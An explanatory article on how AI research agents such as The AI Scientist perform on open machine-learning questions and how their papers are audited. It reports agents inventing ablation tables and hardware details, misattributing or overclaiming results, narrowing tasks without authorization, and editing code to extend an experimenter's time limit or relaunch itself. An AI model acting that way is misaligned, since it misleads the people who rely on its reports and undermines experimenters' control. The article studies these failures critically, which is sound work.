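# How AI agents behave when given open machine-learning research questions, 2024–2026

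## Research agents, open questions and how their papers are judged

A research agent is a language model that carries a research project through many steps with little or no human help. It plans, writes and runs code, reads the results and writes a paper about them. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold (or "harness" in some papers), turns that text into actions by supplying tools, memory, instructions and a loop to work in. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes an agent as a language model with tools, running in a loop.

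Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, note that most autonomous research systems work on machine learning, where an experiment often needs only code, data and computer time. The field also draws attention because many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, consider the evidence for that assumption thin.

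### One pass through the loop

In an invented example of the loop, a user asks an agent why small text classifiers make so many mistakes on film reviews full of typing errors, and what would help. The classifiers are programs that sort the reviews into positive and negative.

The agent first searches scholarly indexes and the open web for work on misspelled text, noting which remedies other researchers have tried and looking for data and code it can reuse. Based on what it finds, it picks a hypothesis, for instance that the classifier treats a misspelled word as an unknown word, so training on deliberately misspelled copies of the reviews should help. Next it writes programs to make the copies, train the classifier and measure its accuracy, the share of reviews it sorts correctly, on a test set not used in training. It also needs a baseline, an existing method to compare with, which here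 is the same classifier after ordinary training.

The agent then launches the training jobs for its experiments, watches for crashes, fixes what breaks and repeats each run with several random seeds, the numbers that set the random choices made in training. When the jobs finish, it reads the results and decides what they mean. The system presented in *PaperClaw* (2026) classifies the outcome of each test as supported, refuted or inconclusive. If the hypothesis fails, the agent can backtrack, abandoning the approach and returning to an earlier choice, for example to try a different explanation of the mistakes. Otherwise it writes the paper. In the invented case, it writes that its method reaches 91% accuracy on misspelled reviews, against 84% for ordinary training. Throughout this process, the scaffold keeps a log of what the agent does, runs and reads.

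Systems differ in how strictly they follow this order. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes four phases in The AI Scientist, the first widely known system of the kind: generating ideas and checking them against the literature, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it automatically. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) stress that research is not linear, since a reviewer's objection can send the author back for more experiments. They also warn that early mistakes grow in later stages. For example, a bug in the program that makes the misspelled copies would affect the accuracy, the table and the conclusion.

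### Fixed-score tasks and open questions

Many tests of AI agents remove the hardest part of this loop by settling in advance what counts as success. In these fixed-score tasks, a program measures the result by a chosen metric. A small example is *autoresearch*, a 2026 program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), the agent receives a program description and a metric, then repeatedly proposes a change to the code, trains briefly and keeps the change only if the metric improves.

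An open question has no reference answer, and no single score can determine whether an attempt succeeded. For the question about misspelled reviews, for example, an accuracy of 91%, even if correct, would not explain why the classifier fails. The agent would still have to show that unfamiliar words cause the mistakes and find an experiment that could disprove that explanation. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on research directions from working scientists, makes a similar distinction. In an "optimize" task, the agent must find a method that beats a baseline on a given metric, while in exploratory work it must decide what experiment would answer the question before it runs anything.

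The line between open questions and fixed-score tasks is not sharp. A scientist can ask for a faster algorithm, which gives the agent a number to beat, but leave open which comparisons are fair and what the result explains. Fixed-score tasks are objective, repeatable and easy to scale, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, but they don't test whether an agent can choose among hypotheses or recognize that an approach has failed. How much that omission matters for AI development is uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much frontier work depends on open-ended research and how much on raising well-specified scores.

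### What can be wrong with a reported 91%

An open question has no known answer to check against, so a reader has to check how the agent got its number and what conclusions that number supports. A claim of 91% accuracy on misspelled reviews, for example, can be faulty in quite different ways.

The most serious problem is fabrication, where the agent reports a result, number or experiment that it never produced. For example, the training job might crash without leaving a results file, and the agent might type 91% into its table to fill the gap. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity in these systems, describes a less blatant form, in which the agent generates placeholder data after a run fails, then reports the outcome as if the analysis had worked. The agent would then have calculated the 91%, but from made-up reviews.

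*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) uses "misattribution" for a number that an agent produced but reported for the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent reports that a classifier scored 91% on misspelled reviews, when it scored 91% on correctly spelled reviews and 83% on misspelled ones. The paper separates misattribution from fabrication because the remedies differ. A search for invented numbers will miss a real number reported in the wrong place.

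An agent overclaims when it reports a result accurately but draws a broader conclusion than the evidence supports. Suppose the 91% is correct for English film reviews from a single website. If the agent writes that its method makes language models robust to noisy text, it is also making a claim about other languages, other kinds of text and much larger models, none of which it tested.

A paper can also have correct figures and still contribute nothing new if it presents an idea already in the literature as new, which is called rediscovery. For example, training on deliberately corrupted copies of the data is an old technique, but an agent that searched only for "misspelled film reviews" could miss it because earlier authors wrote about "noise" and "augmentation". Gusev and Bernal Neira cite tests from 2026 in which novelty-checking software also missed earlier work that was scattered or absent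 from the index.

Lee and colleagues define scope reduction as replacing required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective without authorization. If the user had asked for five languages and a comparison with the strongest published spelling corrector, and the agent ran English only against ordinary training, its 91% would come from a narrower and easier test than the user requested. Researchers often trim their plans, and Lee and colleagues grant that such changes can be reasonable, but an agent that makes them unasked has not followed its instructions. *RECLAIM* (2026), a study of whether agents can reproduce published claims, uses the label "scope-substitution" for a similar behavior, in which the agent measures an easier variant and reports that number in place of the required one.

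An underpowered experiment is too small to detect the effect it looks for. Suppose the true accuracies are 91% for the new method and 89% for ordinary training, and the agent tests each method on its own set of 100 reviews. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone moves it, is

√(0.91 × 0.09 / 100 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 percentage points, about twice the difference itself. At the usual 5% significance level, such a test would detect the two-point advantage in roughly 8 of 100 repetitions. To detect it in 80 of 100, the agent would need about 3,500 reviews for each method, or fewer if it tested both methods on the same reviews.

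A test this small can mislead in either direction. Chance alone can produce a large gap, or it can produce a null result, meaning that the test finds no statistically significant effect. A null result does not by itself show that no effect exists, so an agent also overclaims if it concludes from 100 reviews that misspelled training copies are useless.

### Who judges the paper, and from what

These faults leave their traces in different places, so the choice of judge largely decides which of them come to light.

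The cheapest judge is an AI reviewer, a language model that scores a paper as a conference referee would. It can point out a missing baseline, a test set of only 100 examples or a conclusion much broader than the experiments support. But it is usually given only the text, so it can't distinguish fabricated results from measured ones. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), an agent could invent all of its ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes) and the reviewer would have no way to notice. *FARS* (2026), which covers another automated research system, reports that such reviewers also miss nonexistent citations and methods that don't match the code.

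Much of this weakness comes from what the reviewer is given. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, and several credited an AI reviewer with examining the code. One described a computational bias that no one could have found from the manuscript alone.

In blind peer review, human referees judge the paper without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. This guards against prejudice and holds the agent to the same standard as human authors, but that standard is not very firm. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tells referees to examine the core arguments and does not expect them to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions,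 and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira review, referees found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in a manuscript.

A good referee may still recognize a rediscovery or demand a larger test set. But when a paper misattributes a 91% result and the correct figure is 83%, the 83% is in a file the referee will probably never open. Acceptance is also weak evidence that a system works reliably, because the developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many and disclose only the accepted ones.

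In expert grading, someone who knows the question well gives one paper much more attention. A specialist is best placed to judge whether the idea is new, the data suitable and the answer worth having. In a shadow evaluation, for example, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. In the approach used by Lee and colleagues, scientists set out beforehand the conditions that a paper must meet. An AI judge then answers narrow questions about the submission, which are easier to settle than whether the paper is good science. A condition such as "reports accuracy in all five languages" would immediately expose the scope reduction in the invented case.

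Kirgis and colleagues, who introduced shadow evaluations, warn that reviews take days, which limits a study to a handful of papers. They also warn that their graders know a machine wrote the paper and may prefer the approach they took themselves. Even experts need the records, because a specialist who reads only the finished paper can find a reported figure of 91% plausible when it is wrong.

To establish where the 91% came from, an auditor has to find the run in the logs, check in the code what the script measured, and compare that with the paper. The auditor can also find choices that the agent didn't disclose, such as training on a fraction of the data or reporting the best of twenty runs. Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor on papers with planted or naturally occurring faults of this sort. It did little better than chance when it had only the paper, but clearly better when it also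 had the logs and code, so they want journals and conferences to require both for AI-generated research.

Finding the number is harder than it sounds. The value 0.91 may occur dozens of times in an agent's files, as a setting, a progress reading or the accuracy of some other model. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker for this problem:

1. It collects every value in the result files that rounds to the reported one, which for 91% means anything from 0.905 to 0.915.
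2. It scores how many words each file entry shares with the sentence or table cell in the paper, so that an entry under "misspelled, test, accuracy" scores well and one under "training settings" does not.
3. It repeats the scoring for ten decoy values (here 81%, 83% and so on up to 101%, leaving out 91% itself) and certifies the claim only if the true value clears a fixed threshold and outscores every decoy.

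If a careful search finds no file containing the 91%, the agent may have fabricated the number, or may have computed it and failed to save it, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such a number "not found" rather than fabricated. Even if a file does contain it, the experiment can still be unsound, for example because test reviews leaked into the training data.

Inspection also depends on records that people can obtain and read. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) observes that traces of a model's reasoning are usually too long for human review, and that a model's stated reasoning may omit what drove its answer. Of the 24 runnable systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% release code, but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run. Even complete logs would not show whether an idea is new. Judging that requires a search of the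 literature and someone who knows it.

### The models behind the cases

The language models inside research agents improved greatly between August 2024 and late 2026. On MLE-bench, which scores agents on machine-learning competitions, the best result rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira. On the research-level mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, the best score rose from under 2% in November 2024 to 98% in September 2026, though the 2026 score is on a later, revised set of problems. A failure from 2024 is therefore evidence about a 2024 model in its scaffold and may not apply to current agents.

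## The AI Scientist of 2024 and its independent audit

Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, released The AI Scientist in August 2024 with researchers from the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. In its announcement, the company called the work the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery and put the cost at about $15 per paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the accompanying technical report, makes similar claims but also advises readers to treat the generated papers as hints of promising ideas rather than take their content at face value.

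### A pipeline that starts from human code

The system started from a template that a person wrote for each topic, not from a research question alone. The template contained a small working program that trained a model on a standard task, a script for drawing plots, and an empty conference paper with section headings. The person also supplied one or two seed ideas, such as changing the learning rate. Lu and colleagues prepared templates for three topics: small diffusion models, small language models trained on text such as Shakespeare's works, and "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has learned its training data.

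A language model then proposed ideas one at a time, given its earlier ideas. For each idea, it wrote a description and an experimental plan, and scored the idea for interest, novelty and feasibility. To check novelty, the system searched Semantic Scholar, a free index of scientific papers. The model compared the results with each idea and dropped the ideas it judged not to be new.

Aider, an open-source coding assistant running on the same kind of model, edited the template's program to carry out the plan. If a run crashed or took too long, the system returned the error to Aider, which could try up to four times to fix the code. After each completed experiment, Aider wrote lab-journal-style notes and planned the next one, for at most five rounds. It then used the notes to fill in the empty paper one section at a time, and was instructed to use only real results and citations. The system found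 the references in a further 20 rounds of searching.

In the last step, an AI reviewer based on GPT-4o scored the paper's text using the NeurIPS referee guidelines, but it could not see the figures. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 65%, against 66% for human referees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. However, it accepted 31% of the papers it should have rejected, compared with 17% for the humans.

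Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline with four models on all three topics. The totals below combine their results, with the cost per paper calculated from the approximate cost of each run.

| Model | Ideas | Marked as new | Experiments completed | Papers | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | about $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | about $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | about $0.33 |
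| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | about $5 |

Each model judged whether its own ideas were novel, and this check removed few of them, only 8 of 154 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experiments then failed for 38% of the ideas that passed. GPT-4o lost many more papers at the writing stage because it often produced LaTeX, the typesetting code for scientific papers, that did not compile. The AI reviewer's average scores ranged from 2.0 to about 4.1 across models and topics. The best generated paper scored 6, around the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper.

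### "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising"

Lu and colleagues examined one of these papers in detail, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", which the system produced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper is about diffusion models, which generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. The template's models were tiny and generated two-dimensional points that together formed shapes such as a dinosaur.

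The idea was that a model must get both the overall shape and the fine detail right, so it might do better with a separate network for each. In simplified notation, the new design computes

output(x, t) = w₁(t) · G(x, t) + w₂(t) · L(Ux, t), where w₁(t) + w₂(t) = 1.

Here x is a noisy point and t is the current step. G is the "global" network, which takes the point unchanged, and L is the "local" network, which takes a version that U has expanded from two numbers to four. A third, smaller network learns the weights w₁ and w₂, so the balance between shape and detail can shift as the noise disappears. The language model rated its idea 9 out of 10 for interest and 8 for novelty, and the literature search found nothing to contradict it.

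The execution impressed the developers. Aider implemented the design, refined the weighting network when early results were poor, and added a plot, not included in the template, of how the weights changed during denoising. The main results in the 11-page paper matched the logs exactly. The paper's reported KL divergence on the dinosaur data, a measure of how far the generated points are from the true distribution, fell 12.8%, from 0.989 to 0.862.

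The explanation for this improvement was much weaker. U produces four numbers, but the code passes only the first two to the local network, so that network never receives an enlarged input. Lu and colleagues suspect that the design instead worked because two networks with learned weights resemble a "mixture of experts", an arrangement in which several subnetworks specialize in different inputs. The second network also makes the model larger, so a fair test would have compared the design with a single network of the same total size. The developers concede that the system often failed to control for size or computing time.

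The paper also claimed a "3.3% improvement" in KL divergence on the "moons" dataset, where the result had worsened from 0.090 to 0.093. It named the wrong graphics processors because the agent had no information about the hardware and guessed. The AI reviewer asked for more detail on the enlarging step but did not identify the error, gave the paper a score of 5 and recommended rejection. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it succeeded.

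### Invented tables and longer time limits

Other runs had more serious problems. An early writing prompt told the system to always include confidence intervals and ablation studies. When it had not run any ablations, it sometimes invented the entire table. Lu and colleagues say they resolved this by telling it to include only results it had directly observed, but it continued to make up details such as the hardware. Some of its language models also achieved impressive scores because the code leaked information about the text they were supposed to predict. The system also sometimes misjudged which of two numbers was larger.

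When some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The scaffold passed each time-out to Aider as an error to fix, and a longer limit removes the error just as faster code does. In another run, the system wrote code that relaunched itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In a third, it saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

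Lu and colleagues saw implications for AI safety because the system had bypassed a constraint set by the experimenters, though nothing in these accounts suggests that it was trying to escape supervision. They recommended running it in an isolated environment with restricted internet access and storage. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the system's developers, includes the episode among 26 accounts of unexpected behavior in AI systems and argues that such behavior is commonplace in modern AI.

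### Twelve ideas about greener recommendations

Much of the early praise for The AI Scientist came from people who had not run it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested it independently by asking it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, programs that predict what a user will like.

A third-year computer science student set up the AI Scientist and ran the experiments with GPT-4o. The researchers had expected to need only a prompt but spent about 15 hours writing the template, which trained a simple rating predictor on MovieLens-100k, a public dataset of film ratings. They supplied two seed ideas, and the system generated ten more.

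Five of the twelve ideas (42%) never produced a working experiment, because Aider could not fix its coding errors and often cycled through flawed versions of the same program. Twelve ideas on a single dataset are weak evidence for a failure rate on their own, but the developers found a similar rate in their runs with GPT-4o, where about half of the ideas that passed the novelty check failed at this stage.

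Completed experiments could be just as misleading. One seed idea was e-fold cross-validation. K-fold cross-validation splits a dataset into k parts and trains a model k times, testing it on a different part each time. E-fold saves energy by using fewer rounds when they give a reliable enough estimate. The system planned to compare 2, 3, 4 and 5 rounds, but its code always used 2. The system also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline, and its comparison made e-fold look more accurate. Beel and colleagues call this result impossible because e-fold is designed to save energy and cannot perform better than k-fold.

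Another paper claimed its algorithm was energy-efficient because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds. It did not test whether the one-second difference could be due to chance, and it did not discuss the increase in memory use.

The system also changed very little of the code it received. The template's program had 6,260 characters. Aider added an average of 529 characters (about 8%) in the first round and no more than 118 on average in any later round. Beel and colleagues conclude that the system reworked the template and did not devise new methods.

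All seven working experiments became manuscripts of six to eight pages. Four contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. Beel and colleagues do not separate fabricated numbers from misattributed ones. Four had structural faults such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper had five references, and only 5 of the 34 references across all seven papers dated from 2020 or later.

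The AI reviewer recommended rejecting all seven AI-generated papers. It correctly objected to the use of a single small dataset but missed the flawed experiments and missing sections. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, although conferences had accepted five of the ten. This casts doubt on the near-human performance that Lu and colleagues reported, though ten papers are too few for a firm conclusion.

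Beel and colleagues still considered the system a milestone. Each manuscript cost about $6 in model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work, whereas they estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours. They compared the system's output to the work of a student rushing to finish an assignment, and thought an instructor who did not look at the code might let it pass.

### Known methods that passed the novelty check

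The novelty check performed worst of all in this audit. It marked all twelve ideas as new, including micro-batching, an established way to train a model on small portions of data at a time. It also passed adaptive learning rates, a seed idea that Beel and colleagues had supplied and knew to be old. The check did not approve everything automatically, since in earlier trials the system had occasionally marked an idea as not new.

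The design of the novelty check explains much of this. The check retrieves up to ten results per query, with titles and abstracts but not full papers, and can repeat the search up to ten times. If the model finds no clear match, it labels the idea new. To catch an idea that has already been published, the search must find the earlier paper and the model must recognize that it describes the same idea. If the search misses the paper, the system treats the lack of a match as evidence of novelty.

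A new name alone can make the first step fail. For "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a search for "dual-scale denoising" looks for papers about scale and noise, but Lu and colleagues consider the closest earlier designs to be mixtures of experts. Papers about those designs use terms like "experts", "gating" and "routing". A person who knows the field can see that a gate choosing between experts does the same job as a learned weight choosing between branches, but a keyword search misses the connection because the terms differ.

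Renaming does not explain every miss. Micro-batching kept its usual name, and the e-fold paper cited no earlier work on e-fold cross-validation even though Semantic Scholar listed papers with that exact term. In these cases the system may have used poor queries or failed to recognize relevant papers in the results.

### Experts look for the original

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. When an expert reported a close match, Gupta and Pruthi asked the earlier paper's authors to confirm it. Previous studies had instead asked experts to rate how novel a machine-generated idea seemed, and an expert who doesn't know the original work can easily give an unoriginal idea a high score.

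The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either restated an existing method point by point or borrowed substantially from earlier work, and the original authors confirmed these cases. The share rises to 36% if unconfirmed matches are included. None of the copied documents credited its source. Some gave familiar components new names but left the method unchanged.

The documents included both papers by The AI Scientist and research proposals from other language-model systems, so the 24% is not a plagiarism rate for The AI Scientist alone. One of the papers was "DualDiff", another design with two expert networks for diffusion models. Lu and colleagues had praised it in 2024 as a "radically different take" on the idea behind their dual-scale paper, but a specialist in diffusion models thought it resembled existing work.

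Experts told to look for copying may see it too readily, so confirmation by the original authors is important. But 13 people cannot know the whole literature and will have missed some sources. The true share could be higher or lower than 24%.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could detect copying in place of the experts, using documents whose sources they knew. A language model could usually recognize the copying when given the original paper, but it did much worse when it had to search for the original. The AI Scientist's search fails at the same step, retrieval, when an idea has been renamed. A better model using the same search would help only to the extent that it guessed the right search terms.

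The developers rejected the accusation of plagiarism, telling *Nature* that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. Byeongjun Park, a researcher whose own methods closely resembled those in one AI-generated manuscript, also did not consider the two similar enough to be plagiarism. The developers have a point, since the 24% does not show how often the same experts would find uncredited sources for human papers. But forgetting to cite related work is a much smaller fault than presenting a method that matches an earlier one step by step, and the developers' reply does not explain such matches.

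### Faults that outlasted the first version

Later work removed some of these limitations. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which the developers published in *Nature* in March 2026, also covers a successor that writes its own starting code, so it needs no template. This system explores several versions of the code and continues from the best, so its experiments no longer have to follow one fixed order. The developers also report that newer language models produce better papers, although the evidence comes from their own AI reviewer.

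The same article still lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among common failures. The 2026 tests cited by Gusev and Bernal Neira show that novelty checking also remains unreliable.

The instruction to report only observed results addressed the most blatant fabrications, but it doesn't prevent misattribution, because an agent can observe a number and then copy it into the wrong table. In a 2026 benchmark of newer agents, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

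## AI Scientist-v2: a workshop acceptance and an audit of its methods

In April 2025, Sakana AI and its academic partners released AI Scientist-v2, the template-free successor to their first system. One of its papers passed peer review at a conference workshop, and the developers called it the first fully AI-generated paper to do so. Later that year, Luo and colleagues tested how this system and a similar one make choices that readers of the finished paper cannot see.

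### From a template to a tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that replaces the original AI Scientist's fixed sequence of experiments with a search over many versions.

The user supplies a broad topic. A language model turns it into a short proposal with a hypothesis and a list of experiments, and can search Semantic Scholar while writing it. The work then goes through four stages: a minimal working version, tuning of settings such as the learning rate, the main experiments, and ablation studies. In each stage the system builds a tree in which every node is one version of the experiment, with its code, results and plots.

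1. The language model writes a plan and a program for a new node, and the scaffold runs the program for up to an hour.
2. If the program crashes, the scaffold marks the node as "buggy" and saves the error message. If it finishes, a second model that can read images checks the plots. A missing legend or a misleading plot also makes the node buggy.
3. The scaffold picks several nodes to extend in parallel. The model tries to repair a buggy node or improve a working one, and a language model judges which working nodes look most promising.
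4. At the end of the stage, a language model chooses the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The scaffold also repeats the best experiments with new random seeds to measure how much the results vary.

Backtracking is easy because the earlier nodes remain available. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that papers scored higher when the system was allowed more nodes, although the scores came from the developers' own AI reviewer. The checks mostly catch crashes and bad plots, so a program that runs smoothly and draws a clear plot of the wrong quantity can still pass as a working node.

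### Three manuscripts for a workshop on negative results

The developers tested the system at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 on ideas that unexpectedly fail. The organizers consented, and the developers agreed in advance to withdraw any AI-generated paper after review, because researchers had not yet settled on rules for publishing such work. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

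The developers chose which ideas to pursue and which manuscripts to submit, but did not edit the code, results or text of the submitted manuscripts. The system first generated about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, then about 20 more after the developers changed the prompt to favor practical fields such as agriculture and public health. The developers picked three of these ideas, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the manuscript they judged best for each idea. Their criteria included whether the code ran and correctly implemented the idea.

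Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' papers are ready for review. The comparison is reasonable, but a professor making that decision supplies scientific judgment. The developers also say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one acceptable paper, not how often it would.

The workshop received 43 submissions, including these three. Reviewers gave one of them scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in roughly the top 45%. The other two, on mislabeled training data and on detecting crop pests, did not reach the acceptance threshold. The developers withdrew the successful paper as planned, so "accepted" here means the organizers would very likely have accepted it.

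The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³ ≈ 0.97), and about two would be accepted on average. One acceptance in three is therefore no better than typical submissions would do, even though people had already chosen the best manuscripts. Three papers are too few to estimate the system's success rate.

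### What the accepted paper got wrong

The accepted paper is about compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network that has learned to calculate 3+4 and 7×2 should also manage 3×2. The system trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal "hidden state" after each. It added a penalty to the usual training objective:

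total loss = prediction error + λ × average of ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The hypothesis was that the network would combine familiar parts more reliably if its hidden state changed less between symbols. The experiments did not support this. Accuracy was about 84% without the penalty, and a stronger penalty left it unchanged or lowered it.

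Reviewers liked the clear account of a negative result. They asked why the penalty would be expected to help, and wanted tests on other kinds of networks and on real data.

When the developers reviewed the paper and its code themselves, they found more basic problems. The code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, rather than to the hidden states. The paper describes the method as a penalty on the hidden state, and one reviewer had summarized it that way. The penalty therefore pushed the representations of symbols such as "3" and "+" closer together, which makes them harder to tell apart. The negative result is weak evidence about the paper's hypothesis because the system tested something else.

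The test data were also faulty. The generated code drew random expressions from a very small pool, and Yamada and colleagues estimated that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. According to the paper, however, none of the 200 test expressions appeared in training.

The true overlap was probably much higher. With the numbers 1 to 9 and two operators, there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The probability that 1,000 random training examples miss a particular one is

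(161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002,

so nearly every test expression would also appear in training. The lower figure of 57% is what one would get by counting each distinct test expression only once, which gives about 115, and dividing by 200. On either count, the experiment was a poor test of whether the network could handle new combinations.

The system also misread some of its results. A version of the network with an attention mechanism, which lets it weigh different parts of the input, scored 100%, but the paper described its accuracy as similar to the baseline LSTM's 84%. When the developers reran both networks with numbers from 10 to 19, the attention version fell to 56% and the baseline to 0%, so the perfect score had largely reflected an easy task. Smaller mistakes included a caption that confused accuracy with loss and a citation of a 2016 textbook for the LSTM, which dates from 1997.

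The developers still scored the paper 5 out of 10, a borderline accept for the workshop, and thought none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference. A workshop on negative results is a lenient test of a system like this, because a bad idea and a bad implementation of a good idea can both end in "no improvement", and a referee who has only the paper will struggle to tell which happened.

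### Carl and Zochi

Autoscience Institute, a start-up, made a similar claim for its agent Carl in March 2025. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers, which had "varying levels of human input". Accounts based on the company's statements describe less human involvement. AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025) calls it minimal, and SiliconANGLE (2026) relays the company's statement that the work needed only minor human edits.

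Intology's system Zochi met a higher standard when ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper "Tempest" for the main program in 2025. The paper is about jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce output that its developer tried to prevent. According to ACL (2025), the conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions for the main program, or about 20%. Intology said in its announcement, excerpted in *Zochi publishes a paper*, that humans only helped prepare the manuscript, typically by making figures, formatting citations and fixing small problems.

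Luo and colleagues describe both systems differently, saying that human experts must check the output before experiments begin, before writing begins and after the paper is finished. At any of these points, a person could stop a weak project without editing it. The disagreement about Zochi may come from a change of version, since Intology says it used a substantially more advanced system for the ACL paper than for earlier workshop papers.

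"Minor edits" can therefore leave out the most valuable human contribution, deciding what to continue and what to throw away. Zochi's acceptance is the most impressive of the three because of its venue. AI Scientist-v2 offers better evidence about how such a system works, because its developers released the code and published their criticisms of all three manuscripts, including the two that failed.

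### Why one acceptance is weak evidence

The NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, in which two committees reviewed the same papers, show how much luck a single acceptance involves. The 2021 experiment covered a random sample of about 10% of submissions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that one committee rejected 52% of the papers the other accepted, and accepted 17% of those the other rejected.

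Those rates correspond to each committee accepting about 25 of every 100 submissions, with only 12 papers accepted by both. If the second committee had chosen at random, they would have agreed on about 6. So referees recognize quality to some extent, but many papers near the threshold could be accepted by one committee and rejected by another.

A developer can benefit from this disagreement between review committees by submitting many papers and disclosing only the accepted ones. If a company submits ten papers that one committee would reject, and each has an independent 17% chance of acceptance by another, the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%.

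AI Scientist-v2 avoids this problem by reporting both rejections and stating that nothing was submitted to any other venue. Autoscience's figure of three out of four is also more informative than a single success. Neither figure counts the ideas and manuscripts that people discarded before submission, which matter just as much for judging how reliable a system is without supervision.

### A task with a known ceiling

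Selection can also happen inside the system, before any person sees a manuscript. To study this, Luo and colleagues tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, an open-source system from the chip company AMD and Johns Hopkins University. Agent Laboratory starts with a person's research idea, then reviews the literature, plans and runs experiments, and writes a report. It can pause for human feedback at each stage or run without it.

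The researchers invented a task in which a program must classify sequences of colored shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "accept the sequence if it contains exactly three triangles and the fourth symbol is red". Existing datasets would have made the results hard to interpret, because a model might have memorized the answers in training or might choose a dataset because it is popular rather than because it is easy.

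Because they wrote the rules and generated the data, they knew how difficult each dataset was. They could also add a known number of wrong labels, which set a limit on the score an honest experiment should reach.

### Choosing datasets and metrics

In the first test, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. The datasets' names were random letters, so the only clue to a dataset's difficulty was its best previous score. The researchers had invented these scores and made them higher for easier datasets.

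Agent Laboratory mostly did not use that clue. In 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four datasets on the list, whose order changed from run to run. AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups, but only 18% when the researchers removed the previous scores from the prompt. Easy datasets produce high accuracy, which can make a method look strong. But the previous scores on them are also high, so this preference alone does not show that the system chose datasets to exaggerate its improvement over earlier work.

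The test of metrics followed a similar plan. The researchers defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. The shape-weighted version is

SWA = Σ sᵢcᵢ / Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the number of different shapes in sequence i, and cᵢ is 1 if the classifier gets that sequence right and 0 if it does not. A sequence with four different shapes therefore counts four times as much as a sequence with one. The color-weighted version uses colors in the same way. By planting wrong labels among the sequences with the most shapes or the most colors, the researchers could make either metric look worse.

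Which metrics Agent Laboratory reported depended on their order in the prompt, not on which came out higher. When the shape metric came first, it reported only that metric in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less favorable one. When the color metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the shape metric, which was the more favorable one, but three runs are too few to show a pattern.

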